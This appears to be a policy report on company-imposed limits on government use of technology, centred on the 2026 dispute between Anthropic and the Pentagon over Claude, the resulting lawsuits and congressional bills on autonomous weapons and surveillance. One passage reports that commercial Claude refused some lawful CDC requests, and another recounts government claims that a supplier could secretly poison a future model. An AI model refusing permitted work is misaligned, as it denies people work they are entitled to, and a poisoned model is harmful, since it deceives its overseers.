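In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that the Israeli army's Unit 8200 had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. Employees had been protesting for months against Microsoft's work for Israel, and the company had fired several of them. On 25 September Smith told staff that a review had found evidence supporting parts of the story. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so the company had switched off some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

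Microsoft enforced its contract terms against a military customer, but this had little effect beyond that contract. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved the data out within days of the original report and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft kept its other contracts with Israel. It had depended on journalists to learn what was happening because it does not normally look at what customers store. Enforcing a limit would be even harder on a classified network.

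No new statute followed. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft's role in the storage. The complaint relied on existing European law, so even a finding against Microsoft would not create a new rule for other suppliers.

### Do laws copy company limits?

The Next Web's *Microsoft’s pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules* (June 2020) took a more hopeful view of these limits. In this view, a company that gives up a market shows that the restriction is bearable, so legislators can write it into law without much opposition from business. State and city laws are a fair test of this because there are enough of them to compare with companies' earlier limits.

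San Francisco banned its agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition in May 2019, 13 months before the three pauses. At least seven American cities had blocked government use by the time Inslee signed Washington's law, according to ETCentric's *Washington Inks Facial Recognition Law Backed by Microsoft*. These bans went further than any big supplier's policy at the time, so the cities weren't copying one. More places passed bans after the pauses, including Portland, Oregon, in September 2020. The pauses may have helped, but the Floyd protests explain both the pauses and the later bans. The later bans suggest that the pauses did not remove pressure for laws, at least locally. The ACLU welcomed Amazon's extension of its pause in 2021 and in the same statement asked legislatures to end police use "regardless which company is selling it".

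Washington State is the best evidence that standoffs produce lasting legislation, since it adopted a rule much like one Microsoft had proposed and largely promised to follow. But Microsoft secured the rule by having a proposal ready and lobbying for it, not by refusing to sell. It also kept more control over the text than Culpepper's work on business power would lead us to expect for a company that had campaigned in public. One reason may be that the legislature finished the bill in the first weeks of the COVID-19 outbreak, when few voters were watching.

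Congress passed no statute on facial recognition, but Washington State passed one mostly on Microsoft's terms. Counsel Stack's *Washington § 43.386.080* shows that the warrant rule is still in the state code for 2026, so the statute has lasted. Microsoft's public campaign was probably a major cause of the law. The 2020 pauses could not have been a cause, because they came more than two months after Inslee signed it.

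Several of the stricter laws did not last as well. In 2022 Reuters reported that places that had restricted facial recognition were reconsidering the restrictions as crime rose and police lobbied for the technology.

| Place | Original rule | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| California (2019) | No facial recognition on police body cameras for three years | Expired at the start of 2023 |
| Vermont (2020) | No police use without the legislature's approval | Exception for child sexual exploitation cases in 2021 |
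| New Orleans (2020) | No police use | Council allowed it for violent crimes in 2022 |
| Virginia (2021) | No local police use without the legislature's approval | Legislature allowed it, with conditions, from July 2022 |

The laws in Virginia and New Orleans lasted less than two years before legislators reversed them, while Amazon's pause was still in place in January 2024. A company's promise can therefore outlast a statute, especially if the company gives up only a small market. But the pause bound only Amazon, and without the laws, police in New Orleans or Virginia could have gone to another supplier.

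## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, 2025–2026

When Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018, the Pentagon found other suppliers and left Google alone. But in 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the use of Claude, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon tried to stop defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic sued in two courts. One ruled for it in August, and the other against it in September.

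### From the 2025 contracts to "all lawful uses"

Claude was the first leading AI model to reach the government's classified networks, through Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

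Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically, because it could not see what the military typed into Claude or switch Claude off once the Pentagon had installed it.

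In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic must first remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

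The Pentagon had made its demand months before the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, so the raid cannot have started the dispute. The military reportedly used Claude in the operation, and some accounts trace the dispute to questions Anthropic asked about how the military was using its model. Those questions may have made the dispute worse.

### What the emails show

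Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, emailed each other and exchanged draft contract terms from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The emails became public through the California lawsuit at the end of June. In *Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) concluded from the emails that the two men were arguing about who decides how the military uses advanced AI, rather than about access to Claude.

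On 15 January Amodei attributed the limits to Anthropic's testing and "our understanding of how these particular models behave". He wrote that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the military ran its operations. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of allowing all lawful uses. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

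Michael testified that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. This was the most damaging detail for Anthropic. The company presumably meant to offer flexibility, but a commander could reasonably see it as having to phone a supplier in the middle of an operation. Michael later described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any control beyond the two limits.

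### The February ultimatum

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that he had other vendors and that none of them would ever have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its contractors and other agencies. He suggested that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential.

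Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order that every federal agency "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

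The paperwork came afterwards. On 2 March Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, signed a four-page memo calling the company an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. The Pentagon had never publicly designated an American company in this way. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

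The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies dropped Claude within days. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

### The case for the Pentagon

The Pentagon's main argument is that the government, not its suppliers, should decide how the military uses their software. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws and funds the military, and courts can review what officials do, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If each supplier could ban uses that the law allows, the limits on American forces would depend on which company's software they used, and a company could change those limits when its management or its views changed. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority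 belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", in a post that MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted in April.

The department also argued that "all lawful uses" was not a request for unlimited power, because existing law limits what it can do. The Constitution restricts searches, and FISA generally requires a court order to target an American's communications for intelligence purposes. For weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

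The directive is the weak part of this argument. The department can change it, and the Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment, as the directive uses the term, does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can deploy a weapon that then finds and attacks targets by itself, and the directive sets out how officials approve such weapons. "All lawful uses" therefore includes the use that Anthropic refused.

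A more practical argument for the Pentagon is that a supplier's values can affect its product even if the supplier never interferes. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic fixed the problem, and nobody suggested that it was deliberate. But a military planner would reasonably worry that a model might refuse a lawful request during a battle, and testing might not reveal every such case.

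All of this is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, and Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so. The Pentagon needed a stronger reason to call Anthropic a security risk, and most of the litigation has been about whether it had one.

### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. A language model can misjudge a situation in ways its makers did not predict. The danger grows when it acts with little supervision, and with weapons a single mistake can kill people. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, and it is fairly ordinary for a manufacturer to refuse to certify its product for a use it considers unsafe.

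The surveillance limit is more of a political judgment. Anthropic argued that legislators wrote the existing rules before AI made it possible to analyse so much information so cheaply. In his public statement on 26 February, Amodei gave the example of records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, which the government can buy without a warrant. No analyst could read all of these records, but an AI system could combine them into a profile of nearly anyone. If every purchase is legal, a rule allowing "all lawful uses" would not prevent this. Anthropic also made the technical point that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

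Anthropic's position doesn't really conflict with the objection that Congress, rather than a supplier's contract, should fill a gap in the law. The company was declining to provide a service until Congress filled the gap, though another supplier could still do the work.

The immediate stakes were small for both sides. According to the Congressional Research Service, there is no public sign that the Pentagon uses Claude or any other leading AI model in autonomous weapons. The dispute was mostly about future uses and principle, which may be why both sides found it hard to compromise.

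### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post. It said it had the same two concerns as Anthropic, plus a third about using AI to automate important decisions about people, such as "social credit" scores. But its contract allowed "all lawful purposes", and the published wording barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract referred to the laws and policies of the time, so later changes to them would not loosen the contract's limits. It also kept its models in the cloud, where it could run its own safety checks, rather than installing them on drones or other equipment. In early March, after criticism, it added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

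In an internal memo that soon leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater". OpenAI's terms add some protection, because violating them would be a breach of contract. But they mostly repeat duties the government already has, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that went beyond the law.

xAI had accepted "all lawful use" for classified work before the deadline. Google reportedly agreed to similar terms in April, with wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but no power to veto the government's lawful decisions. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from several companies on its classified networks, among them OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products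 from all its systems within 180 days.

Culpepper's research on business power would lead us to expect this, since each company made its own arrangement once the government's position was clear. Some of their staff disagreed, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, though in a personal capacity.

The government kept some ties with Anthropic. In April it began talks with the company about Mythos, a new model that is good at finding software weaknesses, and press reports said the NSA was using the model. In June 2026 Anthropic's models became subject to export controls, which restrict foreign access and are separate from the designation.

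### Two supply-chain laws

The letters Anthropic received on 4 March relied on two different statutes, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (Wiley Connect). This is the main reason the litigation is confusing.

The older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, comes from the NDAA for 2011. Congress feared that foreign suppliers might hide malicious code or faulty parts in military systems. The law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons and command. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would work, and explain the decision to congressional committees.

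The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lets the head of any agency exclude a supplier from that agency's purchases of information technology more generally. The agency normally has to notify the supplier and give it 30 days to respond, but when there is an urgent national security need, it can exclude the supplier first and do both afterward.

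The laws also define a supply-chain risk differently. Under the older law, it is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, while under the 2018 law it can come from "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. Neither law gave Hegseth the power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and the government eventually conceded that he had no legal authority for that part of his post.

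| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What the designation covers | National security systems | The Pentagon's information technology more generally |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early order | Designation blocked, 26 March | Designation left in force, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |

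Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. It could not combine them because challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the appeals court in Washington. Anthropic (2026) told that court in its brief that it did not receive the department's full written determination until 19 March, ten days after suing.

### The San Francisco case

On 26 March, Lin blocked both posts and the designation under the older law. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully moving to another supplier. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency pause.

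On 27 August she made a final ruling, mostly in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements. The best evidence was the government's own words. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth complained in his post about the company's "arrogance". She also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no warning or chance to respond.

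Lin then rejected the security argument. In March Michael had told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or change it during a military operation. He dropped the claim a week later, and neither side now disputes that Anthropic cannot access a model after the Pentagon installs it. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do this, and that the Pentagon tests each new model and chooses when to install it. Anthropic differed from those suppliers only in having argued with the Pentagon in public.

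The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the intelligence official the department's rules specify. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

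I think Lin's finding of retaliation is convincing, mainly because the officials announced the punishment before they wrote the justification, and one of them still expected to sign a contract.

### The Washington case

On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to pause the designation under the 2018 law. According to the docket summary in the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war.

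This order left the San Francisco injunction in place, because the two orders concerned designations under different laws. Some accounts get this wrong, including one by the Congressional Research Service, which wrote that the order undid the injunction. Lin noted in August that the government had been complying with her injunction for more than five months. Together, the two orders meant that the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own contracts, while other agencies could keep using it and defence contractors could use it for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

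On 3 June the department reaffirmed the designation, and Anthropic filed a second petition to preserve its right to object (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The court combined the two petitions.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk that the 2018 law covers. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, left it to the president and the defence secretary to weigh the dangers of relying on an AI model whose maker might constrain it, and found no violation of the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Notice & Comment, a legal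 blog.

Anthropic had far more outside support in this case, but that did not change the result. The opinion lists 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic, including ones from former judges, retired military leaders and the American Civil Liberties Union, and one supporting the Pentagon.

The two rulings can both stand, since they concern different designations under laws with different definitions. The 2018 law's phrase "any person" more easily covers a supplier with no hostile intent. But the judges disagree about whether the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking out and how far courts should defer to officials on national security. Each court's constitutional reasoning binds only the courts under it. The government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold until the Washington court ruled, so judges in California may soon have to consider the same questions.

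### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

Others made the same complaint. The technology trade body CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply-chain risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed which threats it had in mind. Seventeen former officials from both parties, including Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, filed a brief in support. They pointed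 out that no other appeals court can revisit the ruling on the 2018 law, so it will govern every defence contractor unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it.

By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many, but the sharp disagreement between the two courts also makes a rehearing more likely. There was no sign of a settlement.

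Even a complete victory for Anthropic would produce no binding rule on surveillance or autonomous weapons, because the company did not ask either court to decide whether the Pentagon may use AI for those purposes. A victory would make it harder for the government to punish the next company that refuses to allow such uses, but the government could still cancel that company's contract and buy from a competitor that had accepted "all lawful uses".

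## What Congress did in 2026 about military AI and surveillance

Neither court that heard Anthropic's lawsuits had to decide whether the Pentagon may use AI for domestic surveillance or for weapons that fire without a person's approval. Several senators tried to settle both questions through legislation in 2026, but by 9 December Congress had enacted no limit on either use. The most serious attempt was a Senate committee's draft of the yearly defence act, which covered both subjects but left the Pentagon a lot of discretion. Congress also let Section 702 lapse in June, although that had little to do with AI.

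### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last revised it in 2023. It allows weapons that choose their own targets, as long as commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that this judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Suppose a commander sends out a drone to destroy any radar it finds in a certain valley within the next hour. The drone selects the specific radar, but the commander's choice of the valley, the hour and the type of target can be enough to satisfy the directive.

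The directive also requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and three to approve it again before the military uses it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews if there is an "urgent military need".

### Three years of reporting duties

Congress was paying attention to the directive before the dispute. The defence act for 2024 (section 251) required the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for 2025 (section 1066) required yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the department had approved and deployed. The act for 2026 (section 1061), which became law in December 2025, required the department to notify the committees of each waiver in writing within 30 days, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must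 be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

These are binding rules, but only about information. A department that waives its reviews and reports the waiver on time has obeyed the law.

Most of what Congress did on military AI in those years was like this. The 2026 act had nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of them meant to speed up adoption. One required the department to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models, but the method isn't due until June 2027 and the assessments of major systems aren't due until January 2028. Major systems are those with at least 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the assessments could therefore miss a powerful model that a few dozen people use for important decisions.

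Another provision created a steering committee of senior officials to plan for more advanced AI, including guardrails that keep humans making decisions. It got no staff or budget of its own. Its report is due on 31 January 2027. By the end of June 2026, there was no public sign that the committee existed.

Congress thus still expected the department to write its own rules at the end of 2025, when the argument over Claude was private.

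### The bills of spring 2026

Slotkin introduced her bill on 17 March, less than three weeks after Trump's order against Anthropic. By mid-June Adam Schiff, Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly had introduced bills of their own, and so had Chris Coons and Jack Reed together. All six senators are Democrats.

The bills overlapped but differed in important details. Gillibrand's bill, introduced on 2 June, would have banned AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons as well as from launching them, according to the Arms Control Association. Kelly worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam on a bill requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) defines force as "kinetic", meaning physical, so the definition would not cover a cyberattack.

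A rule about responsibility also differs from one about judgment because it mainly settles who answers for an attack afterward, not what a person considers beforehand. A commander who let a drone choose its own targets would be responsible for the result even if nobody had looked at the targets. Kelly's wording avoids the excuse that the machine did it, but it doesn't necessarily require a person to consider the targets before an attack.

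The bills even defined autonomous weapons differently. The text of S. 4656 published by Congress describes a weapon that can "select and engage" targets without further intervention, while S. 4697 describes one that can "identify, select, or engage" them. Only S. 4697's definition would cover a weapon that finds targets by itself but waits for a person to fire. Militaries already use AI heavily to find targets, so the choice between "and" and "or" would have decided whether the law covered much of what exists today.

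### What the Senate committee approved

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence act for 2027 on 10 June. Its AI sections largely follow the Coons-Reed bill, introduced two days earlier, and borrow a lot from Kelly and Subramanyam. The Republican majority accepted the language into the base text, the version a committee starts from, so the Democrats did not need to win an amendment vote. Given the two-day gap, the senators had presumably agreed on most of the wording before Coons and Reed published the bill.

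The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), as the Coons-Reed bill is formally known, begins by making it department policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI "to the extent practicable", with rigorous human oversight. A weapon would then go through several stages:

1. The department puts it in one of two levels. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk to human life if they fail, and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate to high risk.

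2. Before prototyping or formal development, the under secretary for research and engineering verifies the design. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator before continuing. The design must account for risks to people and things that are not targets, and lawyers must do a preliminary review.

3. Before the military fields the weapon, the same official verifies it again, in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. This covers training, the controls, protection against tampering, and an updated legal review.

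4. Each verification lasts three years. A "substantially similar" variant of a verified weapon counts as verified too.

The Pentagon's testing director would separately have to ensure that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Operators would need a way to switch off a weapon that was behaving illegally or in ways nobody intended.

The committee's version also requires records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These may be the most useful additions, because the public and Congress know very little about how often such systems go wrong. Recording the logic of a large neural network is difficult, since even its makers often can't explain a particular output.

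Much of this would turn existing policy into law, which has some value because the department could no longer drop the rules on its own. The bill would add a permanent section to the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces, so it would not expire with the year's budget. Only the requirement to report annually to Congress would expire, in 2037.

But the bill is looser than the directive in at least one respect. It gives the verification to a single under secretary, while the directive requires three officials to approve each stage. Emil Michael held that under secretary's post when he negotiated with Anthropic and signed the memo calling it a security threat. The under secretary could also waive the updated legal review for more than a year if the weapon was for a real conflict or a "compelling national interest", which is when a legal review matters most.

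### Exceptions

The bill exempts ten categories of system from its general policy, duties and reviews. Nine are fairly routine, such as mines, unguided bombs, unarmed vehicles and defences against incoming missile salvos, and most of these match exemptions already in the directive.

The tenth exemption is more important. It covers weapons that nobody continuously monitors, if the defence secretary decides after a review that they are safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary must notify the defence committees, and the exemption takes effect unless one of them objects within 30 days.

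A reasonable argument for this exception is that if a machine makes fewer mistakes than a tired operator, requiring the operator would get people killed. But the safeguard is legally shaky. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overrule an executive decision only by passing a law, so a committee's objection probably could not bind the defence secretary. A secretary who wanted good relations with the committees might respect it anyway.

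The exceptions do not apply to the bill's three outright bans, which cover the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, certain surveillance inside the United States, and lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The last ban depends on that phrase, which comes from the directive, and the department can largely decide what it means.

Enforcement would fall mainly to Congress, because a court would be unlikely to hear a lawsuit about how the military used a weapon abroad and the defence committees control the department's money. The testing rules also need money, but the testing director's office faced a proposed two-thirds budget cut in the year Congress was considering giving it this extra work.

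Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, credited the Senate with taking steps to regulate military AI but thought important gaps remained in protecting civilians. That seems right, because the committee set out a careful process for approving autonomous weapons but wrote very little about when the military shouldn't use them.

### The ban on domestic surveillance

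The surveillance clause would require the Defense Department to get a warrant based on probable cause before using AI for "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" people reasonably believed to be in the United States. It would also forbid collecting, searching or analysing information about them in unconstitutional ways, "regardless of the origin of the data used". The clause would apply to the NSA, which is part of the department, but not to the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security.

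Taken alone, those words are stricter than Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance of Americans, because they would require a warrant to track even one person, American or not. The remark about the data's origin seems to address Amodei's complaint that the government can buy Americans' records and feed them to an AI system.

The clause then exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If buying the records is legal and no law forbids analysing them, the department could argue that the exemption covers the whole activity. On that reading, the clause would ban only surveillance that is already illegal, which is close to what the Pentagon meant by "all lawful uses".

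A court could read the exception more narrowly. If the exception covered everything that no law forbids, the warrant requirement would do almost nothing, and judges usually avoid readings with that result. They might decide that "applicable provisions" means statutes that specifically authorise surveillance, such as FISA. But the government would apply the clause first, often in secret, and a judge could correct its reading only after somebody found out about it. The clause needs a definition of "applicable provisions" or a shorter exception.

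The Arms Control Association noted that the committee's protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills. The Bloomberg Law headline *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) therefore overstated what the text would do.

### The House version and the June memorandum

The House took a much lighter approach. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, the draft from its subcommittee on cyber and information technology, includes a section titled "Update of Policy on Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the Pentagon would have to establish or revise guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions on the use of force.

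The House section is broader than the Senate's approach in one useful way. It covers planning, target development and recommendations to attack, where a person may formally make the decision after a computer has done nearly all the analysis. Directive 3000.09 mostly concerns the weapon itself. But the House section would let the department decide what the guidelines contain, so the department could comply with guidelines that restricted nothing.

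ARI, an advocacy group, urged the Senate and House Armed Services Committees in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) to ensure that members of the armed forces have the final decision over lethal autonomous weapons. The letter cited Vice President JD Vance, who had recently called for life-and-death decisions to stay in human hands. The administration was therefore not hostile to the principle, but it objected to a supplier enforcing it.

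Meanwhile, the White House was changing policy without Congress. On 5 June, five days before the Senate committee finished, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that called for a revised Directive 3000.09. It also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to update their purchasing so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". Having several suppliers makes it easier to do without any one of them, which reduces the influence a company like Anthropic can have by refusing.

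The revision could also affect the Senate bill, which uses the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment," and refers to some related directives "or successor" versions. If Congress enacts that phrase without defining "appropriate," a new directive could change what the law means in practice without Congress amending it. The committee's extra requirements, such as a way to stop the weapon, would limit this somewhat.

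### The fate of the defence bill

Must-pass bills usually pass, but the defence bill met heavy Democratic opposition in 2026. In July Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version because of the war with Iran, which also held up the AI rules that their own colleagues had written. The committee Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary* had praised the House bill as it left committee for continuing "strong bipartisan work", yet nearly all House Democrats voted against it on the floor on 22 July. It passed by 216 to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, said that supporting anything on defence meant "de facto supporting this war".

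The House also voted to attach the SAVE America Act, which would impose stricter identification rules on voters, before sending the defence bill to the Senate. Trump had said he would sign nothing else until Congress sent him the voter ID bill. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), to include strong AI limits in the final defence act.

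Negotiators for the two chambers published a compromise National Defense Authorization Act on 8 December. According to Carter (2026), in *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?*, it provides the defence spending Trump requested but omits another $350 billion the White House wanted. Parts of the text on the House Rules Committee's site also promote autonomy, with requirements for autonomy in unmanned ships and standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones.

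Both chambers still had to pass the compromise, and the president had to sign it, before any of the Senate's rules that the negotiators kept could bind the Pentagon.

### Section 702 lapses

The 2024 renewal of Section 702 ran for only two years, so Congress faced another deadline in April 2026. It passed short extensions that moved the deadline to 12 June. The House then failed to pass a further extension, and Section 702 expired.

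DiMolfetta (2026), in *A powerful spying ability will sunset on Friday*, blamed a surveillance authority's impending expiration on a months-long dispute over privacy and the future of the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. Disagreement over who should run that office became part of the renewal fight, and the White House tried to end it with a nomination (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*). Members of both parties opposed a temporary extension, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026).

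The expiry changed little at first, because the surveillance court's last yearly approval remains valid until 17 March 2027, by the Brennan Center's calculation. Companies must keep handing over data until then. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reports that some lawmakers worried a company might go to court and stop cooperating in the meantime, but that people on all sides expected such a challenge to fail.

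Congress therefore faced less pressure from the June deadline than it did in 2015, when the power to collect phone records was actually about to end. The March 2027 deadline is more serious than the June one.

The main disagreement is still over whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected messages for an American's communications. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) sets out the recent figures:

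| | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets of Section 702 | About 268,000 (2023) | 349,823 |
| FBI searches for Americans' data | 119,383 (2022); 5,518 (2024) | 7,413 |

Defenders of the current system can point to a drop of about 94% in searches since 2022 and to the FBI's internal approval rules, which Congress wrote into law in 2024. The government also says Section 702 contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. In November the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA wrote to Congress that further delay would endanger lives.

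Critics reply that the FBI still approves its own searches. Their case got slightly stronger in 2025, when the number of searches rose by about a third, which the intelligence office called a slight increase. If the FBI really makes only a few thousand searches a year, a warrant requirement would also be less of a burden than in 2022, so the drop since then helps both sides.

By November, members of both parties wanted to restore the power before the new Congress took office, and one Republican senator told Politico that the aim was to put it in the defence act. EFF and more than 25 other groups wrote on 12 November that adding it at that late stage, without a proper debate and vote, would be "a serious procedural and substantive failure". Their complaint was fair, because a member who wanted a warrant rule could have objected only by voting against the whole defence bill. Negotiators had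 not settled the question by 18 November, and the power had still not been restored in early December.

### The data-broker loophole

The same groups asked Congress to close the **data-broker loophole**, the part of surveillance law closest to Anthropic's argument. Since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, police have generally needed a warrant to get a long record of your phone's location from your phone company. But many apps record your location and sell it to data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information, and an agency can buy the records from a broker without a warrant. Agencies argue that a purchase is not a search, because nobody forced the seller to hand anything over.

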